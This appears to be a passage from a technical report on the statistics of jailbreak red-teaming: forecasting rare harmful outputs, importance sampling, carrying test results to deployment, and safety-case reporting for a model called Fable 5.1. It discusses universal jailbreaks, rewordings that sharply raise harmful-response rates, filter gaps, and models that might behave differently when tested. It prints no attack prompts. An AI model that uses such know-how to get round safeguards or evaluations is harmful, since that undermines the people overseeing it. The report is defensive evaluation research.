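3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer inputs.

A straight line on this plot is a generalised Pareto tail with ξ fixed at zero. It means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose one input in 100 has a p(x) above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p(x) above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the line predicts an exponent of 2.7 for one input in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 inputs would then produce a harmful response about 1.7% of the time.

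To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They made each forecast from a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared it with the results in a separate set of up to 90,000. In most of these tests they calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single computation, instead of sampling responses. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

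| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x) in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs with p(x) above a cutoff | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, which suggests that the mildest results are of little use and can mislead. Its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Its forecast of the highest p(x) was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

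Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is closer to real jailbreaking. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a key piece of the forbidden information. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. They restricted this test to topics on which no request in a sample of 100 succeeded more than half the time. Success was still far from rare in many cases, so the low error is weaker evidence of accuracy on extremely unlikely failures.

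In these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. A forecast from 1,000 test inputs to a billion real ones would extrapolate the line by a factor of a million, which is about 1,000 times further than the experiments tested.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast: the line stays straight out to the rarest inputs in deployment, and the test set contains the kinds of input that carry the highest risk. They tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic, defining p(x) as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

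They also worked out where the error comes from. When the forecast uses only the top ten scores, random variation in them usually makes it too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. If a kind of input is missing from the test set, the forecast will be too low, sometimes by a lot.

For jailbreaks, the greatest worry is a kind of input that the test set is missing. Suppose one input in 10,000 uses a technique that defeats the safeguards, while all the others fail in the ordinary way. A test set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing the technique. The top ten scores would then all come from ordinary inputs and may form a perfectly straight line. In deployment, 100,000 inputs would include about ten that use the technique.

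No forecaster can recover information that is missing from the common inputs, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They train the model so that the line's predictions are accurate. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. Nobody has shown that it works for universal jailbreaks.

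### Using mild failures as stepping stones

Mild failures can also help without any curve. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe behaviour over a stated distribution of prompts by passing through a series of rising severity thresholds. The general principle is that a severe failure must also pass every lower threshold:

P(S > c) = P(S > u) × P(S > c | S > u)

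Suppose testers know that one trial in 1,000 scores above u. They then draw 1,000 new, independent trials from those that score above u, and none reaches c. The rule of three limits the chance that a trial above u reaches c to 0.3%, so the overall chance of a trial reaching c is at most 3 in a million. Ordinary testing would need a million trials with none reaching c to get the same limit.

This would be a large improvement on a plain null result, but it is hard to achieve. The fresh trials must represent everything that scores above u, in the right proportions. Testers who generate them by varying the mild failures they already have may never reach a different kind of failure, and the limit would then apply only to the kinds they know. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a method that works towards severe failures could be dangerous even in a test if it produces many of them.

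### Repeated sampling and importance sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate p(x) for rare outputs, one input at a time. They first gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and collected 10,000 responses to each request. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful.

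| Model | Requests with a harmful response when the model always picks the likeliest next word | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. A test with one response per request would have recorded those requests as safe.

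The judge's mistakes matter a lot at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful response for 63% of the requests that never produced one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. An estimate of p(x) well below the judge's false-alarm rate is hard to interpret, no matter how many samples it is based on.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so they use importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces the rare event often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model gives response y with probability p(y) and the altered one gives it with probability q(y), each harmful response counts as p(y)/q(y) of a response. The estimate is the total of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original model responds harmfully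 once in 10,000 times and the altered one does so a quarter of the time, with every harmful response made 2,500 times as likely. Of 100 samples from the altered model, about 25 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,500. The estimate is (25/2,500)/100, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. Sampling 100 responses directly from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones.

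The estimate will usually be too low if the altered model rarely gives the harmful responses that are most common in the original. Suppose the original gives harmful response A with probability 0.00002 and harmful response B with probability 0.00008, while the altered model gives A a quarter of the time but B only once in a million. Nearly every run of 100 samples then contains A but not B, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. About one run in 10,000 includes B, which has a weight of 80, and its estimate is about 0.8, far too high. The estimates average to the true value over all runs, but almost every one is too low, and nothing in the samples shows the error.

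Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the share of harmful responses among the 10,000 direct samples. Most of the estimates were close to the direct figures and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful responses, which are the cases most like a null result. The direct figures are also imprecise when p(x) is low. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and one harmful response gives an interval whose upper end is about 200 times its lower end. The comparison therefore supports estimates down to about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also report some far smaller values, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which nobody could confirm by direct sampling.

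A low p(x) can also rise sharply when the request is reworded. Another language model reworded each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. Some of this rise could come from picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates, but direct sampling confirmed the general effect. When sampled 100 times per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst rewordings. A tiny probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

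### Probabilities down to one in a billion

Checking an importance sampler on much rarer events requires already knowing their probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by using simple events, mostly the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Its method again estimates the probability of an output for one fixed input.

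At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including those it does not choose. Adding up the probabilities assigned to the target word, until it appears or the text ends, gives a precise reference value even if the word never appears. Counting appearances instead would require about 100 billion samples to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

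Yang and colleagues train the altered model gradually, with an objective that rewards making the event more likely and penalizes drifting too far from the original model. They tested the method on over 300 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For 60 events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, they drew 128 samples per estimate after training. On average across those events, 95% of estimates were within a factor of 15 of the reference value.

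Training took another 38,400 samples for each event. Even so, the method needs far less computing than direct sampling for very rare events. With the same number of samples, direct sampling would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing an event with a probability of one in 100 million. For more common events, the training takes more computing than it saves. The method needed over 100 times as much computing as direct sampling for an event with a probability of 0.7%, the appearance of three ordinary words in any order.

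An error of a factor of 15 would be good enough for many decisions about an event whose probability is otherwise unknown to within several orders of magnitude. It is less clear whether the method would do as well on a severe jailbreak because, as in all importance sampling, the altered model may miss some of the ways the event can happen. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostic, which measures how uneven the weights are, can still look good in that case because it is calculated only from the responses that were sampled.

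The method also needs a signal to guide training before the event has ever occurred. For a single word, its probability is an obvious signal. There is no equally obvious one for a Critical jailbreak, whose level depends on what other tools can do and on reviewers' judgement. The two models are also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the longest texts were only 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

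### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

All the methods so far give estimates that could be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for bounds that are certain, again for the outputs of one fixed prompt.

A model's possible responses form a tree that branches at every word. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, even if the search misses most of the tree. A poorly guided search makes the bound less useful, but it remains valid.

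They compared this with direct sampling on a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, which in some cases covers only a handful of complete responses. Direct sampling found no harmful response, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search usually found some, and its lower bounds ranged up to about one in a million. The upper bounds, from about 4% to 28%, still came from the count of clean responses. The true probability could be anywhere between the two bounds, so the comparison cannot show how close the lower bounds came to it.

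A guaranteed lower bound above zero proves that a failure is possible, so it can refute a claim that the failure is impossible. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model after a null result needs an upper bound. In principle, we could get one from the same tree by subtracting from 1 the total probability of all responses confirmed as harmless. This would help only if a few responses carried nearly all the probability, and most long answers can be worded in too many ways for that to be true.

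The certainty also applies only to the arithmetic. In most of the experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any word from a short list. This method can flag harmless responses and miss harmful ones.

### From tested inputs to new ones

An assessor who wants θ has to account for rare inputs and rare outputs together. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating p(x) by importance sampling for a set of test inputs and then working out the risk for new ones. If a share G of inputs has a p(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is:

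P(at least one above τ) = 1 − Gⁿ

If one input in 1,000 exceeds τ, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new inputs will.

They tested this on the 7,725 reworded requests, using a random 30% to predict the risk in the other 70%, and reported accurate predictions. This was an easy test because each request had 25 versions, so a random split left nearly every request in the 70% with other versions in the 30%. Keeping all versions of a request in the same group would have better tested how the method handles new requests.

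The formula also needs a value for G. Angell and colleagues take it from the test set, so for any τ above the highest p(x) in that set, G is 1 and the predicted risk is zero. Estimating the risk above that point requires an extrapolation, such as the line used by Jones and colleagues, which has its own errors. If importance sampling underestimated every p(x) by a factor of ten, the line would start from the wrong values and could easily magnify the error.

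These methods also need access that outside assessors rarely have. Importance sampling requires the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and both versions described here also require the model's weights. A developer could run them on its own models, but a system such as Fable 5.1 has separate filters that block some harmful responses after the model has begun to produce them. The relevant probability is then p(x) multiplied by the chance that the filters miss the response, and none of the four studies measured that chance.

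## Carry the result to deployment and decide what to claim

Clean trials put an upper limit on the severe-failure rate for inputs drawn the way the testers drew theirs. Customers and regulators want to know about the inputs that users will send, which may be very different. Let Q be the distribution of inputs in the test and P the distribution in deployment, and let p(x) be the probability that input x causes a severe failure. The test provides evidence about θ_Q, the average of p(x) over Q, but the failure rate in deployment is θ_P, the average over P. If all 6,500 trials were independent and clean, they would put an upper limit of 4.6 in 10,000 on θ_Q but no limit on θ_P.

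Kaur shows this with a counterexample. In a numerical version, suppose a model fails severely on every request in one language and on no others. Only one test prompt in a million is in that language, so θ_Q is one in a million, and a campaign of 6,500 prompts has a 99.4% chance of finding no failures. But if 90% of users write in that language, θ_P is 90%.

### Assumptions that connect the test to deployment

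The simplest solution is to draw the test inputs at random from deployment traffic, which makes P and Q the same. Developers can rarely do this before a release, and old traffic does not contain attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A weaker assumption is that no input is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test:

P(x) ≤ K × Q(x) for every x

θ_P = Σ P(x)p(x) ≤ K × Σ Q(x)p(x) = K × θ_Q

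If K is 10, the test limit of 4.6 in 10,000 becomes a deployment limit of 46 in 10,000. In the language example, K is at least 900,000, so the limit is useless.

A developer can sometimes calculate K. Suppose 6,000 of the test prompts are in English and 500 are in other languages, while half of all users write in other languages. Those languages make up 7.7% of the test and 50% of deployment, so K is 6.5 and the limit rises to about 30 in 10,000. This calculation works only if the test prompts in each group resemble what users in that group send.

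The cap has to hold for every input, including those no tester imagined. If it fails for a share ε of deployment inputs, in the worst case all of those are severe failures, and the limit becomes K × θ_Q + ε. With K = 10 and ε = 1%, the limit is about 1.5%, and further testing on Q cannot lower it below 1%.

Many people would instead assume that deployment must be safer than a red-team campaign, because red-teamers are trying to cause failures and most users aren't. Then θ_P would be no higher than θ_Q. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption for novice attackers, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It requires the red team to be more competent on average than a novice, competitively resourced and well motivated.

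The assumption is harder to defend for expert attackers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving red teams extra advantages, because a bad actor might put in much more effort than the red team can. The assumption can also fail for ordinary users, since testers looking for clever attacks may never send the long, muddled requests that cause accidental failures.

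### Real queries and real conditions

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and the other used a language model's numerical summary of its meaning. On both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries (about 0.18 against 0.06). On two further measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a developer whose model passes both has not necessarily covered typical use.

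Kaur acknowledges an important limit of this comparison. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, which harmful prompts are supposed to differ from, so the benchmarks might still resemble the requests that real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could settle this, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks. Average similarity also doesn't provide a value for K, which depends on the inputs that the test covers worst.

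P covers more than the wording of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a success rate has a clear meaning only for a stated threat model, which includes a definition of success, a distribution over attackers' goals, and the conditions of the attack. When Fable 5.1 was tested on Anthropic's standard harmful requests, it failed 5.33% of the time through the programming interface but 0.47% of the time on the Claude.ai website, where it had a nearly final version of the production system prompt. The two rates differ by a factor of 11, so an assessor who took the website's rate as P for every customer would badly underestimate failures among developers who use the programming interface without a similar system prompt.

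### Exposure

A low failure rate can still produce many failures in deployment. At 4.6 in 10,000, a million comparable requests would produce 460 severe failures on average. To support a claim that the average is at most one per million, testers would need about three million independent trials with no severe failures.

The total depends heavily on how many requests are comparable to the red team's attacks. Suppose a product handles 10 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is an attack of the kind the red team tried. That is 1,000 attacks a day, so the limit allows about 0.46 severe failures a day, or 170 a year. Applying the limit to all 10 million requests would give 4,600 a day. A developer who publishes a limit should also estimate how much of its traffic the limit applies to.

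### After a jailbreak becomes public

A constant θ is a reasonable model of accidental failures, because one user's accident does not make another's more likely. But attackers can copy one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a new universal jailbreak, that people then use it 1,000 times a day, and that the developer takes five days to block it. There would be an average of 500 severe failures a year, but nine years out of ten would have none and the tenth would have 5,000. A constant rate with the same average would produce between about 455 and 545 failures in 19 years out of 20.

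In this example, blocking the jailbreak in one day instead of five would prevent 80% of the failures. Faster blocking need not make the jailbreak harder to find, so two systems with identical null results can carry very different risks.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed how often attackers might have a jailbreak that gets past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. It had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". By February it knew of no such jailbreak since May 2025. It had also learned of jailbreaks privately, through its bounty program and outside testers, and these took longer to fix than it had hoped.

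Nine months without a public jailbreak is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how long each jailbreak would last. Suppose a jailbreak were available on one day in ten. If a new one appeared every 50 days on average and lasted five, the chance of seeing none in nine months would be about 0.5%. If one appeared every 200 days and lasted 20, the chance would be 26%. The record is therefore strong evidence against frequent, short-lived jailbreaks but only weak evidence against rare, long-lived ones, which are more plausible when repairs are slow.

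### The decision threshold

An assessor with a posterior still has to decide whether it is low enough for deployment. Kaur's rule compares the cost of two mistakes, which are deploying a system with elevated risk and needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The loss ratio L is the first cost divided by the second. Deployment is justified if its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of delay:

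P(elevated | result) × L ≤ P(acceptable | result)

The posterior odds of elevated risk must therefore be at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds O0 multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the likelihood ratio must be no higher than:

τ = 1 / (L × O0)

In the example of 100 models, the prior odds were 0.25 and a clean campaign had a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so one clean campaign would justify deployment only if L were 10 or less. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.04, and the developer would need four independent clean campaigns to bring the combined likelihood ratio below it. With the earlier 10% chance of a blind spot, the combined ratio could never fall below 0.1, so more campaigns of the same kind would never be enough.

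τ can also be greater than 1. With L = 100 and prior odds of 1 in 200, for example, τ is 2, and the developer would deploy without any campaign. A reader should then examine the reasons for the prior, because the null result has no effect on the decision.

Kaur calculates how many independent clean prompts each kind of claim requires. The calculation compares an elevated rate with an acceptable rate half as high, except in the first two rows of the table.

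| Claim | Elevated rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% upper limit on the rate, whatever it turns out to be | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of elevated risk have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
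| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row is for an assessor who starts with even odds and has a loss ratio L of 100, which makes τ 0.01. This assessor needs 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Making the failure 100 times as rare therefore multiplies the number of prompts by about 100, while raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it, because the number depends on the logarithm of τ.

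Even if all 6,500 of Trajectory Labs' requests had been independent, they would have been enough to cut the odds of a 1-in-1,000 failure rate tenfold, but not enough to halve the odds of a 1-in-10,000 rate. For failures that rare, a developer could still publish an upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur recommends this instead of reporting that the testers observed no harmful outputs.

The rule considers only deployment or delay, but a developer can also release a system to a small group first. Fewer people could then misuse an unsafe system, which lowers L and raises τ, so weaker evidence would be enough. Choosing L is the hardest part because someone has to judge the relative severity of a catastrophe. Publishing L at least lets readers substitute their own value.

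### What a safety case adds

The last column of the table exceeds the 100,000 prompts that Kaur uses as a practical maximum. If a developer suspects that a category of failure is this rare, Kaur advises them to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to state which other evidence supports the safety claim.

A safety case uses such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's paper describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. Evidence for this can justify a substantial prior probability that severe failures are impossible. In the second, the developer accepts that the model is capable and uses red teaming to argue that its safeguards are good enough. The paper says that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability, but that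 more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to do that. Their imaginary developer follows four steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer's results become a curve showing how many requests the system has answered after a given time.
2. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards that it tested separately. For instance, it adds the time an attacker would lose by having an account banned.
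3. An "uplift model" combines the curves with estimates of how long attackers are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed with the model's help.
4. The developer subtracts the harm to be expected if the assistant did not exist, and checks that the difference is below a set threshold.

In a simplified model, a null result puts an upper limit on the share of attackers who might succeed. Suppose attackers are as skilled as the testers and give up after 10 hours on average, with an equal chance of quitting in every hour. If a jailbreak takes W hours to find on average, the share of attackers who find one before giving up is 10/(10 + W). The 74-hour campaign put a lower limit of about 25 hours on W, so up to 29% of attackers might succeed. A clean campaign of 1,000 hours would raise the limit on W to 334 hours and reduce the maximum share to 3%.

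If 100 attackers try independently and each has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. If a successful attacker publishes the technique, the others no longer need to search for one. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release and watch social media and black markets for new techniques. The developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk reaches the threshold. They assume for illustration that this takes a month, so the evidence has to support an upper bound on the risk a month ahead.

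The argument also assumes that the deployed safeguards are at least as good as the tested ones, and that the model doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. A clean campaign cannot confirm either assumption. If either is false, the hours in the first step don't apply to the deployed system.

Anthropic's February risk report makes an argument of this general kind, but without a numerical uplift model. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty had over 100 active participants a month and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The company also paid outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks. It assumed that a non-expert would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that worked only briefly would have limited use. It concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this area was "very low but not negligible".

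Anthropic acknowledged some weaknesses in the argument. It was unsure whether a short interaction could give an attacker enough help. The outside firms had tried to enter private spaces and found no universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic said they might have failed to get into the right ones. Both the bounty and the dark-web search could miss a jailbreak known only to a small closed group.

A different problem came to light in Anthropic's next risk report, in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and so included the month of the February report. If a share w of traffic bypasses the filters, the overall rate is:

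θ_P = (1 − w) × θ_filtered + w × θ_unfiltered

If w were 1 in 1,000 and 1% of the unfiltered chats led to a severe failure, the gap alone would add 1 in 100,000 to θ_P. The real addition may have been much smaller, since few contractors are likely to want a biological weapon. But a bounty that tests the filters provides no information about unfiltered chats. Finding this kind of gap requires an audit of where the safeguards are running.

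Developers can also look for misuse in deployment. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The absence of Fable cases is weak evidence that Fable's safeguards deter attackers, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those nine months and Fable 5.1 came out after the period ended. Monitoring also misses misuse that attackers successfully disguise, so it needs its own estimate of d.

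Kaur raises the possibility of calculating the most that each kind of evidence could contribute and rejecting any safety case whose claim exceeds the total. Nobody has worked out how to add up such different kinds of evidence, and Kaur is not confident that the idea would work for real safety cases.

### A reporting form for Fable 5.1

Developers could make null results much easier to interpret by publishing a few more numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described the dependence between trials. Kaur proposes a standard form for each model and category of harm, and recommends that developers fix the decision criteria and the rate they want to detect before testing.

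The form below shortens Kaur's and adds fields for stopping, unpublished campaigns and missed failures. The entries come from the part of the Fable 5.1 system card on attacks against its cyber safeguards. "Assumed" marks values that an assessor has to supply.

| Field | Fable 5.1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Severe event | A Critical jailbreak on the draft CJS scale | Published |
| System tested | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards | Published |
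| Procedure | Human testers and automated attackers | Published |
| Raw effort | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests (Trajectory Labs), over 6,700 prompts (10a Labs) | Published |
| Severe findings | None, after Anthropic's review of 11 candidates | Published |
| Unit of one trial | One campaign by one team | Assumed |
| 95% upper limit on θ_Q | 4.6 in 10,000, if all 6,500 requests were independent and the testers missed nothing | Assumed |
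| Loss ratio and prior odds | 100 and even odds, so τ is 0.01 | Assumed |
| How the testers chose requests (Q) | Types of task, but no sampling rule | Missing |
| Expected use and attacks (P), or a cap K | Not given | Missing |
| Planned length and reason for stopping | Not given | Missing |
| Number of campaigns, including unpublished ones | Not given | Missing |
| Dependence between requests (ρ) | Not given | Missing |
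| Elicitation rates (q1 and q0) | Not given | Missing |
| Share of severe failures that the scoring misses | Not given | Missing |
| Results on new kinds of attack compared with familiar ones | Not given | Missing |

The upper limit treats each request as a trial, but the assumed unit is a campaign. An assessor who keeps the campaign as the unit needs q1 and q0 instead, and both are missing. Anthropic could fill in several other fields, such as the planned length and the number of campaigns, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

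The last field matters because Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs reused the tasks from the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. This makes the models easier to compare, but the safeguards may have improved more on those tasks than on others. Gray Swan created its tasks independently, which partly addresses this concern, though its results do not separate new kinds of attack from familiar ones.

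The record supports the claim that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks based on publicly documented vulnerabilities and found neither a universal jailbreak nor a way to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic's statement that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" is also sound if readers take it as a description of the search and accept Anthropic's review of the 11 candidates.

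The record does not support the claim that fewer than 5 in 10,000 attacks on Fable 5.1 will cause a critical failure. That claim would require independent trials, near-perfect detection and real attacks that resemble the test tasks. An assessor who wants a number can instead state how much the null result lowers the odds that a critical jailbreak exists, given an assumed chance that such a campaign would find one if it did. Ignoring false alarms, the null result multiplies those odds by 0.4 if that chance is 60%, and by 0.9 if it is only 10%. A positive control would narrow that range.
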